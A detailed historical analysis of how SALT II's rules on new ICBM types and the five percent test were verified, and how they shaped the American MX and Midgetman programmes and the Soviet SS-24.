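The treaty also set minimum weights for the reentry vehicles on existing types of ICBM. If a missile carried several reentry vehicles, none could weigh less than the lightest one already carried by that type. Without this minimum, a country could have developed smaller warheads for an old missile and left room for more of them.

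A stricter rule applied to an existing type with a single reentry vehicle and a device for aiming it. The reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the missile's throw-weight. On the hypothetical missile, with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, it would have to weigh at least 500 kilograms. If it weighed only 300, the missile might have room for a second or third reentry vehicle, and it would already have a device that could help aim them. Carter had warned Gromyko of much the same danger in September 1977. The rule became part of the argument over the SS-25.

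If the existing missile had no aiming device, its single reentry vehicle could not be lighter than the lightest one on any MIRVed ICBM the country had tested by the cut-off date. Neither rule for single warheads applied to the one new ICBM type, which could carry up to ten reentry vehicles.

### Small steps and old missiles

Because the cut-off date never moved, a country could not get around the test with a series of small changes. If a hypothetical missile weighed 50,000 kilograms at the cut-off date, every modified version had to stay within five percent of that weight, so none could exceed 52,500 kilograms. Had each version been compared with the one before it instead, five modifications could have raised the weight to about 63,800 kilograms, 28 percent more than the original. Later versions of the one new type were likewise held to values fixed during its flight tests.

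A country could claim that its missile was a version of whichever ICBM flown by May 1979 was closest to it. The two did not have to share parts or a design history. The natural reading is that the missile then had to match that one type in every respect, so it could not, for instance, combine the length of one old missile with the throw-weight of another.

This test favoured the country with more types of ICBM to choose from. The treaty lists three Soviet ICBMs that had flown with MIRVs but only one American missile, the Minuteman III. The Soviet Union also had the single-warhead SS-11 and SS-13, and later claimed the SS-13 as the basis for the SS-25. Each old type gave Soviet designers another set of permitted sizes and weights. Read literally, the test also covered retired missiles such as the American Atlas. But a modified Atlas would have had to keep its liquid propellant, and the United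 States had relied mainly on solid-fuel ICBMs since the 1960s.

In July 1979, a newspaper published *The Battle over Verification* (Bennett and Kupperman, 1979), which argued both sides of the treaty. Charles Kupperman, a defence analyst with the American Committee on the Present Danger, opposed it. He wrote that a missile like the SS-19 would be nearly as capable as the heavy SS-18 if Soviet engineers gave it the SS-17's propulsion system or a better version of it. The treaty did permit new engines, but it would still have limited a modified SS-19 to six reentry vehicles and about 4.6 tonnes of throw-weight, compared with ten and up to 8.8 tonnes on the SS-18. His prediction would therefore have required either a violation or a large gain in something the test did not cover. Kupperman also doubted that the United States could detect a violation.

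### What the test left out

Several changes could make a missile more useful in war without affecting whether it was new:

- Better guidance could improve a missile's accuracy. By the usual approximation for attacks on hardened silos, halving the distance by which a warhead typically misses is worth as much as making the explosion eight times more powerful.
- Designers could increase a warhead's yield, the energy of its explosion. The treaty limited the weight and number of reentry vehicles but not the power of what was inside them.
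- Engineers could use stronger or lighter materials and more energetic propellant, provided that a solid-fuel stage remained solid and a liquid-fuel stage remained liquid.
- A missile could move from a silo to a truck or train. The treaty banned mobile launchers for heavy missiles throughout its term, but once the protocol's temporary ban expired, a light missile could become mobile without becoming new.

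Some of these improvements could work together. For example, a lighter guidance system might leave more of the permitted throw-weight for a powerful warhead. Engineers could redesign the hypothetical missile's entire 1,000-kilogram payload, as long as they followed the rules on reentry vehicles.

### What could be measured from outside

The other side could measure most of the properties in the test with its own satellites, radars and listening posts. Photographs could show a missile's length and diameter. Infrared sensors on satellites detected the exhaust during launch, and radars followed the missile along its path. The test site could also offer a clue about the propellant. According to Milburn and Watman, the Soviets tested liquid-fuel ICBMs at Tyuratam and solid-fuel ones at Plesetsk.

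Five percent was a demanding standard for some of these measurements. On the invented missile, it meant a metre of length but only ten centimetres of diameter. Milburn and Watman thought the best American satellites could make out details of about 15 to 30 centimetres. Paul Bennett, an arms control specialist with the Union of Concerned Scientists who supported the treaty in the newspaper exchange, wrote that these satellites could see something as small as a golf ball. If Milburn and Watman were right, a single photograph might not have settled a dispute over diameter. This uncertainty mattered less because a wider missile would normally exceed the weight limit first.

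Weight does not show up in a photograph, but it affects how a missile moves. Telemetry could reveal how quickly an engine used fuel, and from this analysts could estimate its thrust. They could then combine the thrust with the missile's acceleration to work out its mass. Just after launch, ignoring air resistance, the upward acceleration of a missile flying straight up is its thrust divided by its mass, minus the pull of gravity:

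acceleration = thrust ÷ mass − 9.8 m/s²

If the invented missile's engines produced a million newtons of thrust, it would initially accelerate upward at about 10.2 m/s² with a launch-weight of 50,000 kilograms, and at about 9.2 m/s² with a launch-weight of 52,500 kilograms. The extra five percent of weight would therefore reduce the initial acceleration by about nine percent. American radar at Shemya in the Aleutian Islands tracked the descending warheads, and Bennett wrote that this made it possible to calculate throw-weight.

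In early 1979 the United States lost two listening posts in Iran that had tracked Soviet missiles at low altitude. Kupperman argued that the country could now barely verify throw-weight or the power of Soviet boosters. Bennett replied that other radars and satellites could cover much of the gap until the United States improved its bases in Turkey and sent up specially equipped aircraft. Brown estimated that it would take about a year to recover enough capability to verify SALT II, and until 1983 or 1984 to recover all of it. He added that analysts would judge a missile on its whole test programme, so missing a few flights would not matter much.

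Brown was defending a treaty his own government had negotiated, and Bennett and Kupperman were advocates. The Senate committee's findings are better evidence because the committee had reviewed the intelligence and included supporters and opponents of the treaty. It concluded in October 1979 that limits on the characteristics of weapons were far harder to monitor than limits on numbers. Most limits on characteristics could still be monitored "with high to moderate confidence", but confidence was low for some provisions of the treaty. The public version of the findings does not identify those provisions or give a separate rating for the five percent test.

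The difficulty of observing accuracy only partly explains why the test left it out. Milburn and Watman thought the United States could detect important improvements in accuracy, because they would involve changes to the missile's structure and because sensors on ships tracked reentry vehicles as they came down. But showing that an improvement exceeds a set limit is harder than detecting it, because an observer can see where a warhead lands without knowing exactly where it was meant to land.

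The Senate committee found that negotiators had left some provisions imprecise partly because neither country wanted to restrict certain weapons programmes of its own. The two governments' plans for their missiles probably ruled out some possible criteria for identifying a new missile, in addition to those ruled out because they could not be measured from outside.

The choice of properties also affected how much telemetry each side had to leave unencrypted, because the treaty banned encryption only of data needed for verification. There was a strong case that each side had to leave fuel-flow data unencrypted, since it could help establish launch-weight and throw-weight. The case was much weaker for data that showed only how well a guidance system worked.

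The two governments exchanged the number of weapons each had in every category, but they did not agree on figures for the length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight of existing missiles. The United States therefore had to compare its estimate of a new Soviet missile with its estimate of an old one. Suppose American analysts put the old missile's throw-weight at 1,000 kilograms when it was really 1,100. A later version with the same throw-weight would then appear to have ten percent more. Observing more flights of the later missile could improve the estimate of its throw-weight, but would not correct the error about the old one.

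## How the United States used its allowance on the MX

By the spring of 1979, American officials knew roughly what SALT II would allow. For the country's one new ICBM, they were choosing between a large missile that the Air Force had been planning for years and a smaller one that could also go into the Navy's Trident submarines. Carter chose the large one ten days before he signed the treaty.

### Why the Air Force wanted a new missile

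American planners began to look for safer ways to base ICBMs than in silos in the mid-1960s, long before SALT II, when advances in technology suggested that an enemy would eventually be able to destroy any fixed target, according to the Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980). In November 1971 Strategic Air Command, which operated the country's bombers and ICBMs, issued a requirement for a new missile.

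In *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Soule and Davison (1979) expected that by the early to middle 1980s the Soviet Union would be able to destroy more than 90 percent of America's silo-based missiles using only about a third of its ICBM warheads.

The Air Force could have met this threat without a new missile, by moving its existing Minuteman IIIs among many shelters. But it also wanted to threaten Soviet missiles, which were increasingly in very hard silos. Kelly Burke, an Air Force general, described both aims in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Kelly Burke* (1987). He called the size of the missile "an economic issue" because more, smaller missiles could have had the same effect at a higher price.

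In the 1960s Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara capped the ICBM force at 1,000 Minuteman and 54 Titan missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *Insuring Survivability* treats this decision as one origin of the problem. With the number of missiles fixed, the Air Force could add warheads only by putting more on each missile, which favoured a large missile well before SALT II restricted new types.

### The choice of size in spring 1979

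In 1978 Harold Brown told Carter that the MX and the Navy's planned Trident II would each cost about $6 billion to develop. A single missile for both services would save $3 billion to $4 billion in development costs, and a longer production run would cut the price of each missile by 10 to 15 percent. The common missile would carry less than the MX, so the Air Force would need more of them to get the same total throw-weight, but Brown still expected a significant net saving. Brzezinski, who passed the memorandum to Carter, added that the idea needed high-level attention to overcome the services' biases against it.

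The MX was 92 inches (2.34 metres) in diameter, slightly wider than the smaller version at 85 inches (2.16 metres), according to the Christian Science Monitor's *The MX*. Only the smaller version could also be deployed at sea.

The Department of Defense's *ICBM and Strategic Force Modernization Options* (30 April 1979) compared five programmes. The costs below include each programme's submarines, bombers and cruise missiles as well as its ICBMs.

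| Option | New ICBM | Where it would go | Cost of buying the forces through 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Existing missiles stay in silos | $49.5 billion |
| 2 | The largest that SALT II permitted | 200 missiles among 5,200 shelters | $75 billion |
| 3 | Small MX, about 41 tonnes, 5 warheads | 232 missiles on road vehicles | $69.1 billion |
| 4 | Air-launched design, about 68 tonnes, 10 warheads | 70 on alert aircraft, 100 in silos | $77.3 billion |
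| 5 | Common missile (Trident II) | 400 in Minuteman silos | $74.7 billion |

The officials compared the options throughout with the largest missile the treaty allowed, which they put at about 192,000 pounds (87 tonnes) with ten reentry vehicles. They listed it as a disadvantage that the road-mobile missile was smaller than this, because public roads could not take a vehicle and missile with a combined weight of more than 200,000 pounds. They also counted falling short of the permitted size against the common missile. In their closing observations, they gave as one advantage of Option 2 that it allowed the largest missile permitted by SALT II.

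The officials found little difference in value for money. Options 2 and 5 were the most cost-effective, and each cost about $25 billion more than the minimum programme. The officials concluded that the choice between them should rest mainly on non-technical, non-military matters, such as political perceptions, the environment and whether the Soviet Union could verify the number of missiles. They said Option 2 had the "highest perceptual value".

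Soule and Davison found that the cheapest missile depended on how many American warheads had to survive a Soviet attack. They assumed that all three candidates would move among shelters and that the Soviet Union would not add warheads in response. A system designed to have 1,000 warheads survive would cost $34.7 billion with the MX, $31 billion with the common missile and $30.9 billion with modified Minuteman IIIs. The common missile was still cheaper than the MX at 1,500 surviving warheads. The MX was the cheapest only at 2,000, where it would cost $40.7 billion, compared with $41.5 billion for the common missile, and the Minuteman III was no longer feasible.

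William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, gave the White House a less favourable estimate for the common missile. *Memorandum From Fritz Ermarth and Victor Utgoff of the National Security Council* records his briefing of 9 May, in which he said that using the common missile in place of the MX would add about $1 billion to the cost of the land-based system, because the Air Force would need more missiles. He also said that buying Trident IIs for submarines would later be much cheaper. Soule and Davison had credited the common missile with the Navy's savings on development, which probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates.

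Perry's briefing also weakened the argument that only the MX could destroy Soviet silos. Soule and Davison expected the MX to be the most accurate of the three candidates, but Perry was confident that a land-based version of the common missile could be accurate enough to destroy silos. The Navy did not champion the shared design either. Ermarth and Utgoff described the Navy as clearly unenthusiastic about Trident II.

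Carter discussed strategic arms with his National Security Council on 4 and 5 June. The first session lasted 80 minutes and the second, in the evening, almost two and a half hours, according to the source notes in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. Brown, Vance and General Jones attended the first session, as did Carter's chief political adviser, Hamilton Jordan, and his press secretary, Jody Powell.

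On 8 June, Granum (1979) announced for the White House, in *Remarks by the Deputy Press Secretary on the President's Decision on Deployment*, that Carter had decided on "a full-scale MX" in a mobile basing system still to be designed. He described the missile as permitted under SALT II and "as capable as any missile the Soviets can deploy". That description was generous, because the MX would match the SS-18 in number of warheads but have less than half its throw-weight.

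### Whether the treaty's ceiling set the size

The finished MX weighed about 88 tonnes and had a throw-weight of 3.95 tonnes, according to the figures the two governments exchanged for the 1991 START treaty. It was two and a half times as heavy as a Minuteman III and could carry more than three times the load. It had 84 percent of the launch-weight and 91 percent of the throw-weight of the SS-19, which marked the upper limit for a light missile.

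These percentages understate how close the designers came to the limit that American officials were working to in 1979. The Pentagon took the ceiling to be 87 tonnes, and the MX came within two percent of it. The SS-19 actually weighed about 105 tonnes, so the Americans seem to have underestimated it, and SALT II contained no agreed figure for its weight from which they could have corrected the error. If they did underestimate it, the United States gave up about 17 tonnes of permitted launch-weight without knowing it.

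This close match suggests that the ceiling became a target, and the options paper contains further evidence. The air-launched missile in Option 4 weighed only 68 tonnes but could carry ten warheads, or nine or ten if launched from a silo. The United States could therefore have come close to the treaty's warhead limit with a missile about a fifth lighter than the weight limit. The remaining weight would have allowed for more range, heavier warheads or some margin for later changes. These are real advantages, but the officials who criticized the smaller missiles compared them with what SALT II allowed, and did not show that these missiles would leave particular Soviet targets uncovered.

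The treaty cannot have given the Air Force the idea of a large missile. According to a chronology attached to the options paper, the large missile took shape between 1974 and 1976, and a Pentagon review endorsed it in March 1976. That was before Carter took office and more than two years before the two sides agreed on an allowance of one new ICBM. The treaty could still have affected the decision in 1979, when a smaller alternative was available that the Secretary of Defense had expected to save money.

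SALT II made the larger missile more attractive in two ways. First, it limited launchers, so under Options 2 and 3 the Air Force would retire one Minuteman III, with three warheads, for each new missile it deployed. Replacing 200 of them with the MX would add 1,400 warheads, while replacing 232 with the five-warhead road missile would add only 464. Soule and Davison likewise argued that if future agreements limited the number of missiles, large missiles would provide the most warheads within the limit.

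The one-missile allowance also favored a large MX. A small missile would use up the allowance just as completely, and the United States could not then flight-test anything bigger until the treaty expired. A common missile for the Air Force and Navy was an especially poor use of the allowance. SALT II set no limit on new types of submarine missile, so the Navy could have Trident II in any case, and a separate MX gave the country two new missiles instead of one.

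Critics at the time had a more political explanation. An article in The New York Review of Books argued that Carter's officials, who had been sceptical about the MX in 1977 and 1978, came to see it as a way to win over senators who opposed the treaty. The White House denied this, but Carter needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The charge also fits the timing of the announcement, the presence of Jordan and Powell at the meeting on 4 June, and the Pentagon's emphasis on perceptions. None of this proves what Carter was thinking, and he also had a military reason to act, since any new system would take years to build and the threat to the silos was approaching.

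The three explanations apply to different parts of the decision. Military need explains why the United States wanted a new, accurate missile but, given Perry's view of the common missile, not why it needed the full 92 inches. The Senate helps to explain why Carter decided in June 1979 and why his spokesman compared the missile with Soviet ones. The options paper is the best evidence on the missile's size, and it presents the permitted maximum as an advantage in its own right. The treaty probably tipped a close decision towards a design that the Air Force already wanted.

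### From thousands of shelters to fifty silos

Carter had chosen a missile without deciding where to base it. The Air Force wanted 200 MXs and 4,500 vertical shelters for the multiple-aim-point scheme that officials had discussed in 1978. If the Soviet Union could destroy only half the shelters, about half the missiles would survive.

Vertical shelters were the cheapest design, at about $30 billion, but Soviet satellites could not easily confirm that thousands of identical shafts held only 200 missiles. The United States would have the same difficulty if the Soviet Union copied the system. Soule and Davison reported that the administration was therefore considering two more expensive designs that would make arms limits easier to verify: horizontal shelters, at about $32 billion, and a network of trenches with removable roofs, at about $36 billion.

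According to the options paper, officials planned to meet this requirement by assembling each missile and its launcher at a single site outside the deployment area, at a rate of about one a week, and announcing every delivery. The roofs would open so that satellites could see inside. At about one missile a week, 200 missiles would take nearly four years, about as long as the Pentagon had allowed between the first deployment in fiscal year 1986 and the last in 1990.

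SALT II also barred both countries from building additional fixed launchers, and a vertical shelter looked much like a silo. The United States answered that the launcher would travel with the missile, so an empty shelter was not a launcher. The Pentagon expected the Soviets to object strongly, because the scheme would undo much of what they had gained by building their large missiles. The protocol's ban on mobile launchers, which would expire more than three years before the first MX could be in place, was not an obstacle.

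On 7 September 1979 Carter announced a plan for 200 missiles, each moving among 23 shelters in the western desert, at a projected cost of $33 billion, according to the Office of the Historian. The plan required 4,600 shelters in all. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* describes complaints by some conservatives that SALT had dictated the design. They were right about the horizontal layout and the arrangements for counting missiles, but thousands of shelters were needed because of the number and accuracy of Soviet warheads.

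The treaty's ceilings also helped make the shelters workable. SALT II limited the Soviet Union to at most 8,200 warheads on MIRVed ICBMs. Soule and Davison estimated that a system that could preserve 1,000 American warheads against such a force would cost $41 billion, compared with $63 billion against an unrestricted buildup to 23,000 warheads. Carter asked the Senate to put off the treaty in January 1980, so the limit assumed in the lower estimate was no longer guaranteed.

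The MX shelters were losing support in Nevada and Utah, where the Air Force wanted to build them. A U.S. Senate hearing in May 1980 discussed the two states' concerns about the project's scale. By then, basing alone might cost as much as $20 billion, and the administration was asking for another $1.5 billion in the next budget to continue work on the missile. Mormon church leaders came out against the plan a year later. In October 1981 Reagan cancelled the shelters and halved the planned force to 100 missiles. SALT II did not require that cut, since the United States was well below the ceiling on MIRVed ICBMs and could have kept Carter's 200 MXs by retiring Minuteman IIIs.

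Reagan's next plan was to put the missiles so close together that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy or deflect the ones behind them. The site in Wyoming would be fourteen miles long and one mile wide, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*. To destroy a missile in one of the site's hardened capsules, a Soviet warhead would have to land at least twice as close as it would to destroy one in a Minuteman III silo.

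A hundred new silos would have been hard to reconcile with SALT II's ban on additional fixed launchers. American officials called the canister around each missile its launcher, so they could argue that the silo was not one. But the plan failed in Congress before anyone had to settle the point. Three of the five members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it, many legislators doubted that it would work, and in December 1982 the House of Representatives voted to remove the missile's production money. The Christian Science Monitor pointed out that month that defensive missiles might add $20 billion to a programme already likely to cost about $30 billion. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences was also an obstacle to using enough of them.

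Reagan then turned to a bipartisan panel, the President's Commission on Strategic Forces. It is usually known as the Scowcroft Commission after its chairman, Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general and former national security adviser. It held 31 meetings and heard from 203 experts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1983). William Perry was a member and Harold Brown was a senior counsellor, so two of the officials most involved in Carter's decision helped revise it. In April 1983 the commission recommended putting 100 MXs into existing Minuteman silos.

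The MX would now go into the vulnerable silos it was supposed to avoid. The commission argued that the Soviet Union could not easily destroy American bombers and ICBMs in the same attack. Pentagon officials had examined a version of this argument in 1979. If submarine missiles hit the air bases first, the United States would have about 20 minutes to launch its ICBMs before Soviet ones reached the silos. If the Soviet Union delayed the submarine attack, the bombers could escape. The argument depended on a president's willingness to launch within minutes, which the same officials had warned might make a crisis more dangerous.

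Congress accepted the plan at first, but in 1985 it capped silo-based MXs at 50 until the administration found a safer way to base the rest. The Air Force completed that force at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming in 1988. The 50 missiles carried 500 warheads and replaced Minuteman IIIs that had carried 150. The net increase was 350 warheads, compared with 1,400 under Carter's plan.

By 1986 Reagan's staff wanted to put another 50 MXs on trains. In a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, one adviser favoured rail partly because it would answer Democrats who objected that the MX was an easy target. General Larry Welch, the Air Force chief of staff, agreed that rail was the only feasible method, but his staff had talked him out of supporting it because they feared protesters would block the tracks. President George H. W. Bush ended the rail programme in 1991, before any trains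 entered service.

SALT II helped shape the MX basing designs of 1979, when officials spent heavily to make the missiles countable. Its numerical limits had much less to do with the later cuts in the planned number of missiles, from 200 to 100 and then to 50. Those cuts resulted from local opposition, cost and Congress's refusal to pay for more missiles in vulnerable silos, and all three figures were well within what the treaty allowed.

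### The Midgetman

The Scowcroft Commission also proposed a second new ICBM, soon known as Midgetman, which would weigh about 15 tons and carry one warhead. An attacker would gain little by using one or two warheads to destroy a single warhead, whereas the same attack on an MX in a silo could destroy ten. A small missile would also be easier to move by road. The commission wanted future arms agreements to count warheads instead of launchers, because limits on launchers encouraged countries to put as many warheads as possible on each one. The Pentagon's 1979 comparison of the large and small MX had shown the same incentive.

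Midgetman weighed less than half as much as a Minuteman III, so it counted as a new type under SALT II. The United States had already used its allowance on the MX, which first flew two months after the commission reported. The United States therefore could not flight-test Midgetman before the treaty expired at the end of 1985 without breaking the rule.

The commission's schedule avoided this problem. It called for full-scale development of Midgetman to begin in 1987 and for the missile to enter service in the early 1990s, so its first flight would come well after the treaty expired. There is little sign that the treaty delayed Midgetman. The MX first flew four years after Carter's decision. If Reagan had ordered full-scale development of Midgetman when he endorsed the report in April 1983, and it had progressed at the same speed, it would have flown in the spring of 1987, more than a year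 after the treaty expired.

SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM, regardless of whether the missile made a first strike more or less tempting. The United States used its allowance on the MX, a ten-warhead missile that ended up in vulnerable silos. If both governments had carried the limit unchanged into a new agreement, it would have blocked the single-warhead missile that the Scowcroft Commission considered more stabilizing.

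In Congress, the MX and the small Midgetman missile depended on each other for support. Several moderate Democrats, including Les Aspin and Albert Gore, supported a limited number of MXs in return for a commitment to Midgetman and a more flexible American position in arms control. *Memorandum From John Douglass of the National Security Council Staff* describes an unwritten understanding that the administration would let the subject cool for a year after the fight in Congress over the MX. That pause was due to end in December 1986, when Reagan had to decide on the second 50 MXs and full-scale development of Midgetman. That month he approved development of Midgetman and of the rail system for the MX. For fiscal year 1988, Congress gave Midgetman $700 million and the rail-based MX $350 million, according to a later White House memorandum published by the Office of the Historian.

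By then Midgetman had also become an answer to the Soviet SS-25, another mobile missile with a single warhead. In June 1985 Reagan called the SS-25 a prohibited second new type, reserved the right to respond proportionately, and singled out Midgetman as particularly important to that response. The following spring he tentatively decided to dismantle two old submarines to stay within SALT II's limits, and Time's *Salt Shaker* reported that he would speed up work on Midgetman as part of the same compromise. The dispute with the Soviet Union strengthened his case for the missile but did not give rise to the programme, which the commission had recommended in April 1983, nine months before the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking its commitments on new missiles.

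The United States never deployed Midgetman. Bush cancelled it in January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved and nine months after the missile's first successful flight.

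## How the Soviet Union used its allowance on the SS-24

When Vance proposed one new ICBM for each side in July 1978, he expected the Soviet Union to use its allowance on a single-warhead missile. According to the State Department's record of the talks, he told Gromyko that such a missile "fits your force structure". The Soviet government later declared the ten-warhead SS-24 as its one new ICBM.

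Vance was right about Soviet plans at the time. Soviet designers were then working on two new solid-fuel ICBMs, the future SS-25 and the SS-24, and both were supposed to carry one warhead. The Soviet government changed the SS-24 to a multiple-warhead design on 1 June 1979, seventeen days before Brezhnev signed the treaty.

### From one warhead to ten

The Soviet Union began work in January 1969 on a solid-fuel ICBM that could be based in several ways, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *RT-23 / SS-24 SCALPEL*. In the summer of 1976 the government ordered full-scale development of a silo version, the RT-23, and gave the job to Yuzhnoye, the Ukrainian design bureau responsible for the SS-17 and SS-18.

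*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) gives the planned yield of the single-warhead RT-23 as 3.4 megatons, more than four times that of the SS-25. Its figures come from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990.

The most detailed account of the programme is missilery.info's *15P960 Missile Complex 15G60 (RT-23 UTTH)*, which draws on Yuzhnoye's official history. Yuzhnoye planned for the SS-24's first-stage engine to have as much as possible in common with that of the Typhoon submarine's missile.

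In early studies, the missile was much too heavy and the designers could not control it while its stages separated. They solved the control problem by mounting the nose section on a joint and tilting it in flight. In June 1977 the programme's council of chief designers approved this design. The council judged that the missile could lift about as much as the MX but would be less accurate, less ready to fire and less resistant to the effects of nuclear explosions. It partly blamed the shared engine for the missile's performance shortcomings, and told Yuzhnoye to propose ways of matching the MX.

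Soviet engineers were therefore comparing their missile with the MX two years before Carter approved it. The decree of 1 June 1979 replaced the single warhead with eight to ten smaller ones and added aids for penetrating missile defences, according to missilery.info to make the missile more effective in combat. The decree may well have been a response to the American programme, but not to the White House's announcement of the full-scale MX, which came a week later.

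The timing also suggests that Soviet planners knew what SALT II would allow. Eleven months before the decree, Gromyko had offered to accept a free choice of warheads, and the decree's upper figure matched the treaty's limit of ten. But this does not show that the treaty caused the change. If the United States had accepted Gromyko's earlier demand for a single warhead on the new missile, the RT-23 could have gone ahead in its original form.

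### Failed tests and an improved version

Yuzhnoye finished a new design in December 1979, with better engines and the same reentry vehicles as the SS-18. The new missile could not carry ten warheads of the required power to the full range with Soviet technology of the time. Kataev's papers list only eight warheads for the early rail version, although the Federation of American Scientists gives ten.

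The first launch, from Plesetsk in northern Russia on 26 October 1982, was a failure according to the Federation of American Scientists and a partial success according to missilery.info. A second launch on 28 December succeeded, but the Soviet leadership halted the silo version on 10 February 1983. The Federation attributes the decision to test failures, while missilery.info attributes it to work already under way on a better version. Both explanations are plausible, since only four of the missile's eight launches succeeded.

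Some of those launches probably took place after the decision to halt the programme. Evans and Novak (1983) counted four SS-24 tests by late June 1983 in *The Cheating on the PL5*, a newspaper column based on leaked intelligence.

American intelligence did not anticipate the delay. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, 1982-92* (1983), which used information up to 15 February, predicted that the SS-24 would begin replacing older missiles in silos in about 1985. The first SS-24s reached silos in August 1988.

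The improved missile was called the RT-23UTTH, from the Russian initials for "improved tactical-technical characteristics". The government had ordered work on it in the same decree of June 1979, and wanted one missile that could go in silos, on trains and on road vehicles. In September 1982 the chief designers concluded that meeting every requirement would take about 30 percent more power, which would mean developing and testing the engines again. They kept the existing layout so that flight tests could start by the end of 1985, and planned to use more energetic fuel in the upper stages and a lighter structure.

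The Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology, which was also developing the SS-25, was responsible for the road version. This version would have put a missile of more than 100 tonnes on a twelve-axle vehicle. The developers abandoned it when it became clear that the system would not be effective enough in combat.

### Trains and silos

The first rail regiment went on alert on 20 October 1987. Each train had three launch cars with one missile apiece, a command car, cars for the crew and several diesel locomotives. The crew could fire from anywhere along the route. They slid back the roof of a launch car and raised the missile's container upright, and a gas generator then ejected the missile.

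Podvig (2021), in *A note on mobile missiles*, translated an undated document from Kataev's papers that describes how the trains operated. A division of four trains had up to 10,000 kilometres of track, with 350 to 370 prepared stops. Only about a fifth of the mobile missile regiments were normally on patrol or in field positions, and officials were considering halving the number on patrol because they feared accidents and sabotage. According to the document, the Soviet Union deployed mobile missiles because the Minuteman, MX and Trident II were growing in accuracy, power and readiness.

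The silo version first flew on 31 July 1986. Three later flights failed, and engineers had to rework the first-stage nozzle, but the remaining launches in the 16-flight programme succeeded. The first missiles went on duty at Pervomaysk in Ukraine on 19 August 1988, five weeks before the last test flight. By the end of 1989 there were 46 at Pervomaysk and 10 at Tatishchevo in Russia.

Accounts differ on which missiles the silo-based SS-24s replaced. James Timbie, a State Department arms control specialist, expected them to replace SS-17s (*The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25*, 1985). The Federation of American Scientists also refers to former SS-17 silos, but missilery.info identifies the old missiles at both bases as SS-19s. Kataev's figures suggest the SS-19, because they show that the Soviet Union removed 60 SS-19s between 1987 and 1989 while it put 56 SS-24s into silos. Replacing 56 six-warhead SS-19s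 with ten-warhead SS-24s would have added 224 warheads.

The rail force grew from three missiles in 1987 to 33 in 1990. The Federation of American Scientists gives a total of 36, but its figures for the three rail bases also add up to 33. Counting 33 rail missiles, the whole SS-24 force had 89 missiles and 890 warheads at its peak, compared with 50 MXs and 500 warheads.

SALT II's ceiling of 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs would have made a much larger SS-24 force difficult without deep cuts elsewhere. In 1979 the Soviet Union was more than 200 launchers below that ceiling. By 1985, according to Kataev's figures, it had 818, made up of 308 SS-18s, 360 SS-19s and 150 SS-17s. These figures include the few missiles without MIRVs, which the treaty also counted. Under the treaty, almost every SS-24 would have had to replace another MIRVed missile.

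The Soviet Union stopped deploying the SS-24 in silos in 1990, even though at least eight more missiles were ready. missilery.info attributes this to a new Soviet defence doctrine, the conversion of military industry to civilian work and arms talks with the United States. After the Soviet Union broke up, the factory and most of the silo missiles were in Ukraine, which had no interest in making more. Ukraine took its 46 missiles off alert in 1993 and 1994 and later dismantled them. Russia retired its ten silo missiles by the end of 2001 and the last missile trains in 2005.

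### How far the treaty shaped the missile

The SS-24 weighed about 104.5 tonnes at launch. The SS-19, which set the limit for a light missile, weighed about 105. Sokov's *Modernization Of Strategic Nuclear Weapons In Russia* gives throw-weights of 4.05 tonnes for the SS-24 and 4.35 for the SS-19. Soviet designers came within about one percent of the launch-weight limit and used 93 percent of the throw-weight allowed. They knew exactly what the SS-19 weighed, unlike the Americans, who designed the MX to a limit that they appear to have set about 17 tonnes too low.

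The close match between the missile's weight and the treaty ceiling is good evidence that Soviet designers treated the ceiling as a limit, but the silos could also explain it. The new missile was going into existing silos, and the designers reused much of the SS-19's silo structure and protective cover, so it might have weighed about as much as an SS-19 even without a treaty. The plan for a light missile also dated from 1976, when only the first SALT agreements were in effect.

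Soviet designers had another reason to stay below the ceiling. SALT II banned mobile launchers for heavy missiles, so a heavier RT-23 could not have been deployed on trains while the treaty lasted. Podvig notes that the Soviet document from about 1990 proposed lifting the ban on new heavy ICBMs and changing the definition of throw-weight, which was preventing a "modular" design. Some Soviet planners evidently saw these weight rules as obstacles.

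The limit of ten warheads probably had little effect on the design, because Yuzhnoye struggled to send even ten the full distance. To gain range, the designers used the stage that aimed and released the warheads as a fourth stage of propulsion, which increased the payload by up to 15 percent. An eleventh warhead would have meant shorter range or smaller warheads.

Soviet engineers made little use of their freedom to adjust the new missile's size and weight before its twenty-fifth launch. The Federation lists the same diameter, launch weight and payload, and similar lengths, for all four versions that flew. The silo version's first-stage engine had about 30 percent more thrust than the rail version's, but the missile was no heavier, so it would still have counted as the same type.

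The first silo version flew eight times, and the improved one flew 16 times in its main test programme. Those 24 launches do not include the rail tests, so the improved silo missile would have passed the twenty-fifth launch during its own testing if SALT II had still applied. The rule never limited it, because it first flew seven months after the treaty expired.

The temporary ban on mobile launchers had even less effect, because it would have ended on 31 December 1981 and the early rail version did not fly until April 1984. The CIA's *Soviet Mobile Missile Summary 16 March*, which covered the spring of 1983, already lists construction at Plesetsk to support a rail-mobile ICBM.

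### Why declare the SS-24

The Soviet Union was soon testing two new ICBMs, the SS-24 and SS-25, but could declare only one as new. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) points out that the treaty let it choose either. Under the five percent test, however, the Soviet government had a much better chance of matching the SS-25 to an older missile than the SS-24.

| Missile | Stages and propellant | Warheads | Throw-weight or payload |
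|---|---|---|---|
| SS-13 | Three, solid | 1 | 0.5 to 1.4 tonnes, depending on range |
| SS-16 | Three, solid | 1 | About 0.94 tonnes |
| SS-19 | Two, liquid | 1 or 6 | 4.35 tonnes |
| SS-24 | Three, solid | 10 | 4.05 tonnes |
| SS-25 | Three, solid | 1 | About 1 tonne |

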